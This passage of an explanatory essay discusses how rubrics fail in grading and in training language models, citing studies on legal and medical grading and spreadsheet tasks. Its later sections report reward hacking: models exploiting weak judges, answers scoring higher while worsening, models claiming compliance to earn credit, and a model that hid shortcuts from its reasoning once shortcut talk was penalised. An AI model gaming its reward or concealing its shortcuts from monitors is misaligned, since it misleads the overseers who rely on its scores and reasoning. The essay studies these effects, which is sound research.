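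A long rubric can also include more criteria than a good answer needs to meet. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met only about ten of the 30 criteria. Most of the physicians in the pool were still residents, but it is hard to believe that the 20 or so criteria they missed were all essential. The rubrics seem to list what an answer could usefully contain without showing how much would be enough. Zheng and colleagues therefore give a model no credit for a case until it meets ten criteria. They stress that this threshold is based on the physicians' answers and is not a safety standard.

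### Can a rubric cover a single task?

Rubrics can also leave out something essential. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, illustrate this with an invented request. A user wants a column of totals on one sheet of a sales workbook and no changes to the other sheets. The rubric has three criteria, and three attempts get these verdicts:

| Attempt | Has a column labelled "Total" | Totals are correct | Other sheets are unchanged |
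|---|---|---|---|
| Live formulas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pasted numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live formulas, and a restyled header on another sheet | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The first two attempts get the same score. But if someone later corrects a sales figure, the formulas will update the total, while the pasted number will be wrong. No criterion mentions this difference, so the rubric lacks expressive coverage of the one task it was written for.

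A fourth criterion, "the totals are formulas", would separate the two attempts. But another model might write correct formulas in white text on a white background. The rubric would then need a fifth criterion, and a reader can't tell from a rubric alone whether it is complete.

A single well-chosen criterion can express one user's standard for one request, so the counting argument against a fixed list for all tasks doesn't apply here. The difficulty is that whoever writes the criterion has to know that standard, often before seeing the outputs that would reveal it. Even the missing criterion about formulas depends on the user. Hasanbeig and colleagues think this user plainly wants totals that update, but someone preparing figures for an archive might prefer numbers that can't change.

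### Using attempts to repair a rubric

Hasanbeig and colleagues distinguish four defects in rubrics:

| Defect | Meaning | Example for the sales workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | A criterion demands something the task does not require, or something impossible | "The new column is blue" |
| Incomplete | No criterion covers a difference that matters | Live formulas and pasted numbers tie |
| Non-discriminative | Every attempt gets the same verdict on a criterion | All three attempts have a column labelled "Total" |
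| Non-checkable | The evidence does not settle whether an attempt meets a criterion | Restyling a header may or may not count as changing a sheet |

A criterion that every attempt meets isn't always a mistake, because it may be an important safety requirement. The other defects are hard to see until someone applies the rubric to real attempts. RubricCraft therefore has AI agents attempt the task, grade the attempts, look for these defects and repair the rubric.

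The researchers tested RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks with three models. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that had to change matched a reference solution. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs. Rubrics that the same model wrote using only the prompt and the original workbook passed 42.6%. RubricCraft's rubrics failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker had accepted, while the simpler rubrics failed 2.6%.

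Most of this improvement probably doesn't come from the repairs. RubricCraft's rubric writer also saw how the reference solution changed the workbook, which gave it a large advantage. When the researchers graded one model's outputs three times, RubricCraft's first drafts passed 32.7% of the wrong outputs and the repaired rubrics passed 32.1%. The main result is therefore evidence that seeing a solution helps the rubric writer, but not that comparing attempts improves the rubric.

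In that test, the repairs were based on attempts by a single model. Attempts by three different models led to repairs on 20 tasks where the single model's attempt had revealed no need for one. AI reviewers audited 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. They also found that the reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, so some of the "wrong" outputs that the rubrics passed may have been right. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that comparing the attempts could not reveal, because all three models had made it.

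In one real task, the difference between formulas and fixed numbers caused the opposite problem. A user wanted typed-in values replaced with formulas where appropriate, and a model replaced 0.053 with a link to a cell that adds 0.018 and 0.035. The benchmark's checker failed the workbook because 46 cells that should have stayed the same did not match the reference, and this cell was the first on its list. RubricCraft's rubric accepted equivalent formulas and gave the workbook full marks.

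### Answers that the author did not foresee

No examiner can list every good answer in advance, and German examination law allows for this. Examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if it differs from their own. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, shows how hard it is to build this rule into a rubric.

Suppose a rubric gives four points for question A and six for question B, which arises only if the answer to A is "yes". A student with good reasons to answer "no" never reaches B. If the maximum stays at ten, the student can get at most four points for a defensible answer. If it falls to four, the student can get full marks for less than half the work. The original criteria don't specify a fair total for this route, so the examiner has to decide on one.

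A single serious error can also make a high total misleading. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model graded three AI-written judgments for an exam on public procurement. The model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three because of fundamental errors. A rule that such an error means failure might have prevented the high scores, but the study didn't test one, and examiners disagree about which errors are serious enough.

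### Comparing answers without criteria

Graders can avoid criteria by choosing the better of two answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this method with rubrics. They recruited 51 practising lawyers for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview or revising a clause in a client's favour. The tasks and their rubrics came from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers.

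For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality. The prompts asked for excellent, good or intermediate work in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. Each lawyer who worked on a task saw one answer from each level, and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs.

The researchers then measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the intended order and −1 for the reverse. The average across the tasks was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The comparisons also took less than half as long.

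The difference is much smaller for a single lawyer. A single comparison favoured the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The correlations are more extreme because they combine many lawyers' judgments, which removes much of the random error. Each pair of levels on each task had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison were independent and right 66.9% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time.

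Combining more scores can't help a rubric whose criteria don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality levels on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer scored higher more often than not.

### Quality that is hard to list

One explanation is that good legal writing has qualities that lawyers recognise but can't easily list, such as persuasive force. Another is that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. The second explanation fits the finding that comparisons did better among lawyers with different amounts of experience, since less experienced lawyers presumably have less unspoken knowledge. Yang and colleagues can't rule out either explanation.

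Length complicates both explanations. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after the researchers had replaced the lower-level answer with one longer than the excellent answer. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers assume that length helped the excellent answers in the first round as much as it hurt them in the second. The effect of length is then half the difference between the two rounds, or 13.3 percentage points. The excellent answers' advantage over a coin toss in the first round was 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of it. A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily bias, because a longer legal answer may consider more exceptions. But if most of the advantage is associated with length, the lawyers' preferences are much weaker evidence of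 qualities that a rubric can't capture.

Another objection concerns how the researchers created the quality levels. Nagl points out that the prompts changed all six qualities together, and that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Real answers often differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting that kind of difference. If an "intermediate" answer covers the same issues as an "excellent" one in plainer prose, the two should get similar scores on a rubric about those issues.

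The prompts also named the six qualities, so the differences in quality in this experiment came from a list. A rubric based on those six might have recovered the order much better than Harvey's did, although graders would still have had to decide what counts as good judgement. Chen and colleagues use the study to suggest that rubrics can be "structurally disconnected" from the quality experts recognise. The study shows that these rubrics missed differences that the lawyers noticed, but it doesn't show that every possible rubric would miss them.

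### Combining comparisons with a rubric

A preference between two answers also doesn't show the user whether either one is good enough. For example, the better of two parodies may still be unfunny. Similarly, ranking students in an exam doesn't show who should pass or give them the reasons for their marks.

Nagl replies that these are objections to bare preferences, and that graders can combine comparisons with a rubric. A grader could use the rubric to compare two answers, or give a reason for each criterion. There is still no evidence that this works better than scoring each answer with the rubric. On four law-school exams in the United States, a model that compared answers using the professor's rubric agreed with the professor about as well as one that scored them with it. Nagl concludes that such combinations "need testing".

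Another option is to reserve up to a tenth of the points for overall judgement, such as how well the answer weighs the issues, or for a sound solution that nobody foresaw. The examiner would have to justify awarding them in writing. Although the rubric is already specific to the task, these points work like a task-dependent category within it, covering whatever its author failed to anticipate.

### When grading changes the criteria

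The user or examiner may not have a settled standard, although the discussion so far has assumed one, even where the rubric described it badly. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes *criteria drift*, in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. Hasanbeig and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that some criteria exist only in relation to the outputs people have seen.

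Later projects allow for such changes. ResearcherBench tried its criteria on sample answers and revised those that caused problems. RubricCraft automates part of the process by using differences between attempts in place of a person's reactions. It can detect that some attempts use formulas and others don't, but that difference may not show which kind the user prefers.

A revised rubric can mean that people have discovered a standard they already held, or that their standard has changed. Suppose the person who wanted an affectionate Hemingway parody rejects a draft because it explains its jokes. They had never mentioned explanations but would have objected to them if asked, so they have discovered part of their standard. If they enjoyed a joke about the missing screw in the first draft but are tired of it by the tenth, their standard has changed, and they would no longer accept the unchanged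 first draft.

One way to tell these cases apart is to show people an output they accepted earlier. If they reject it now and think they overlooked something the first time, they have probably discovered a standard. If they reject it but think their first verdict was right at the time, their standard has probably changed. This test isn't conclusive, because people can misremember what they used to want, and Nagl cites evidence that graders are drawn towards marks they have already seen.

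People can discover criteria by reading outputs and still use a fixed list, as long as they look at enough outputs before they finalize it. If they record the main reason for each rejection, the Good–Turing estimate can help them decide when to stop looking, though it may fail when a new model makes new kinds of mistakes.

It is harder to account for a change in the user's standard. If a user accepts a draft on Monday and rejects the same draft on Friday, no fixed rule for judging the draft from its profile can give both verdicts. The list would need a category that refers to the date or to what the user has already read. An evaluator could still use Monday's list to compare two models fairly, since it applies the same standard to both, but the user would no longer hold that standard.

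Some standards are supposed to depend on other people's work. In German professional exams, examiners must consider the average results when they set the standard for a pass. They must then apply that standard equally to every exam paper.

If examiners find a defect in the rubric while grading, Nagl recommends that they write a new version, document the change and regrade the earlier scripts on the affected criteria. This makes sense if they have discovered what they should have been looking for from the start. If they have merely grown tired of an argument that dozens of students used, regrading would treat all students equally, but the old standard may have been better.

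## Training a model on a fixed list of criteria

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The usual method is a form of reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them with the rubric, and training makes answers like the best-scoring ones more likely.

Missing criteria do more damage in training than in grading. The rubric for the sales workbook had no criterion that separated live formulas from pasted numbers. If people only grade with it, some attempts get marks they don't deserve. But if developers train a model on it, and pasted numbers are correct slightly more often, the model may end up pasting numbers nearly every time. A rubric that predicts quality well among existing models can therefore stop predicting it for a model trained on that rubric. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for a model raising its score without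 doing what the score is meant to measure.

### Rewarding some attributes and not others

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. The person can reward a machine based on only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. Resources are limited, so once the machine has used them all, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

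The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward the system only for the first two. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can't add up to more than 100.

The same arithmetic works with two attributes. Suppose a medical answer has one score for coverage (how much relevant information it contains) and another for clarity (how well the most important advice stands out). Neither score can be negative, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because readers have limited attention. The patient values both equally, but the reward counts only coverage.

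| Stage of training | Coverage | Clarity | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| No spare attention left | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Much of the clarity gone | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| Highest possible coverage | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training helps the patient at first, because the answer can cover more without becoming less clear. After that, every gain in coverage makes the answer less clear, and the patient ends up worse off than before training.

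Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If clarity were still at 2.8, a slightly less clear answer could cover slightly more, so the reward could rise. The proof assumes only a reward that increases with each attribute it includes, and a limit that lets the machine exchange a little of any attribute for a little of any other.

This outcome may be harmless if the omitted attributes matter little or their minimum is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the total value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the person rewards. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition usually holds when each attribute has diminishing returns on the resources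 it uses. In the example, the total can't fall below 10 because clarity can't fall below zero.

The theorems don't show how soon the losses begin. A developer who stopped training at the second stage in the table would have improved the answer. If a model is still far from the limits of what it can do, training it for a long time on an incomplete list might improve everything the user cares about.

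### Changing the reward along the way

One remedy in the paper is to stop the machine from changing any omitted attribute. In the example, clarity would stay at 6, coverage would rise to 8, and training would stop at a total of 14. This works in theory, but it is hard to make a machine preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to update the reward regularly. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a machine could destroy a great deal of clarity for a tiny gain in coverage before anyone reacted. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* machine, which reduces an unrewarded attribute only as far as it must to increase a rewarded one. The person can then reward whichever attributes currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. If coverage is 8 and clarity is 6, the person rewards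 clarity until both are about 7.1, which gives the highest possible total, 14.1. The person also has to check often enough to keep up with the machine's changes.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome for any number of attributes. In each round, the person rewards only the two attributes with the highest and lowest benefit for the resources they use, and the machine leaves the rest alone. The person no longer has to write a complete list, but to pick those two they must know how much every attribute matters at that moment, which is most of the knowledge the list would contain.

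Contracts have a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete but doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting takes effort, or because no court could check the facts. They also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to renegotiate later. Rewards for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the boat circled targets that gave points and never finished the race. Contracts can work despite their gaps because laws and customs supply the missing terms. In training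 with a rubric, the model that judges the answers can sometimes supply what the rubric leaves out.

### Twenty-nine criteria for medical answers

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), which reduced HealthBench to 29 criteria, is a good test of how far a fixed list can go. The researchers started from the criteria that physicians had written for one of HealthBench's seven themes, tasks with health data such as turning notes into a structured record. They used a model to represent the meaning of each criterion as a list of numbers, and grouped criteria whose numbers were similar. For example, a criterion about invented patient details went into the same group as one about invented laboratory results. The researchers then cleaned up the groups by hand and wrote a general criterion for each.

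Few prompts need all 29 criteria. For example, one criterion requires a combination of therapies, which is irrelevant to a request to reformat a note about a child's ear infection. A language model therefore rates each criterion's relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5, and the system keeps those that score above a fixed threshold, an average of 11.5 criteria per prompt. An answer gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses a point for each undesirable one. The prompt given to the model during training also includes the selected criteria.

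Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the models on the physicians' original criteria for each conversation, to avoid grading them with the list they had trained on. On new conversations from the same theme, training on the selected criteria did about as well as training on the physicians' own. Qwen3-8B, the smaller of two models, scored 0.345 out of 1 when trained on the selected criteria, 0.321 with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and 0.278 with a single instruction to do what the user asked.

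Yang and colleagues also used two tests from outside the training domain. HealthBench Hard contains more difficult conversations, and CSEDB is a Chinese set of clinical cases with a different kind of rubric. Models trained on the selected criteria did better on both tests than models trained with simpler rewards. The next table gives the results without the selection step.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, all 29 | Qwen3-8B, selected | Qwen3-32B, all 29 | Qwen3-32B, selected |
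|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health data | 0.051 | 0.345 | 0.279 | 0.416 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| CSEDB | 0.263 | 0.418 | 0.393 | 0.476 |

Yang and colleagues made selecting criteria part of training for the health-data tasks. For the other two tests, they selected criteria only when the models answered, and put the chosen ones in the prompt. The smaller model did far worse on the health-data tasks with all 29 criteria than with the single instruction to do what the user asked. Evidently, a list that contains useful criteria can still worsen a model's answers if nobody decides when each one applies.

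The 29 criteria achieved a lot in one part of medicine, but they relied heavily on the judge. Ten of them use the word "appropriate" or "inappropriate", as in "recommends the appropriate tests and imaging". When two experts checked whether the physicians' criteria matched the general ones, their guidelines counted this general criterion as a match for one that named sputum culture and urine antigen testing. With the general criterion, the judge has to work out which tests the patient needs. The list can be short partly because many of its entries are task-dependent categories, and the judge uses medical knowledge to decide what they require in each case.

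The number 29 also has no special significance. *ClinAlign* condenses rubrics from 7,034 clinician-checked examples into 119 principles. Broader principles would shorten the list but leave more for the judge to decide.

### Higher scores and worse answers

When a model trains on a rubric, the judge can give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two problems. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which often misapplied criteria, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models checked the results.

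With the weaker judge, the model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In medicine, when this judge had just begun to give credit for a criterion, the whole panel rejected that credit 39% of the time early in training and 65% later. Often the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, or was on the right subject without making the required claim. With the stronger judge, the panel's rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

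The better judge didn't solve the other problem. When the panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. In the example above, coverage also rose while clarity fell.

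The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. Experts can list the facts an answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that they found a correlation and did not test whether a different balance would prevent the decline. They also ran each setup only once, and all their judges were models. Still, each question had its own rubric, so writing separate criteria for each task does not remove the problem.

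### The same criteria with a different rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how developers add up the points. The experiment used Qwen3-4B and two sets of physicians' criteria from HealthBench. Training raised the model's score on the criteria specific to each conversation from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the shared criteria, which were not used in training and cover matters such as clear emergency referrals. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both shared criteria for that case.

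When the points are added up, an answer can make up for a missing referral with easier advice. The researchers tested this before training the model by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than an ordinary paraphrase changed it.

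The paper's remedy is to put the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria in two groups of five. An answer that misses only one criterion, such as an emergency referral, gets 90% if each criterion is scored separately, but 50% if they are scored by group. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the shared criteria. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference.

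This supports the earlier point that a list can contain the right categories and still fail because of the rule for combining them. But the full remedy, which also adds a sentence to each group about what would invalidate it, raised the score on the shared criteria only to 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model. The untrained model has an advantage on this score because its cautious answers avoid many errors, though they meet few of the specific criteria. Even so, most of the loss remains, so missing criteria may well account for part of it.

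The damage also depends on the field. Judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine but almost always preferred the trained one in writing. In science, one judge strongly preferred the trained model and the other the untrained one. One possible explanation, based on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, is that the rewarded and unrewarded qualities compete less in writing than in medicine, but the experiment didn't test this.

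These results are a reason for caution about the 29 medical criteria. Yang and colleagues tested their models on physicians' criteria for each conversation, and in the other experiment, scores on criteria of this kind rose while the answers got worse. However, training shortened their models' answers from an average of 683 tokens to 364. One of the 29 criteria penalises long or redundant answers, so the list did cover conciseness. Short answers can still leave out the most important advice, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training may neglect clinically relevant factors that the criteria don't measure.

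### When the score stops being informative

A model can also earn credit by claiming to have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that scores fell when a judge regraded answers in which the model claimed to be correct or compliant, with instructions not to reward such claims alone. The paper also gives an example of a rubric that provided little further training signal. After 600 steps of training, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them even if they differed in quality.

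Training can also make a model worse on attributes that are on the list. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubrics into separate dimensions of quality and found that scores on some dimensions fell systematically as the total score rose. Training favoured the dimensions with the most criteria. They reduce this imbalance by comparing answers within each dimension. They also use overall preferences between answers to identify dimensions that the rubric lacks. Like the comparisons between lawyers' answers, these preferences could reflect qualities that nobody had listed.

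Adding a stronger judge would not reveal such omissions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks reward hacking by having a stronger judge than the one used in training grade the model's answers every 20 training steps. Both judges use the same criteria, so a growing gap between their scores shows that the model is exploiting the training judge. If the criteria leave out clarity, the scores can match even as the answers become harder to understand.

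### Penalising a model for discussing shortcuts

Google found a similar effect when a single fault was penalized. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report describes a small training run in which developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A shortcut here is a way to get the reward without properly solving the task. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related words in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common (figures quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

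If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google analysed the run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects what a model writes in its reasoning.
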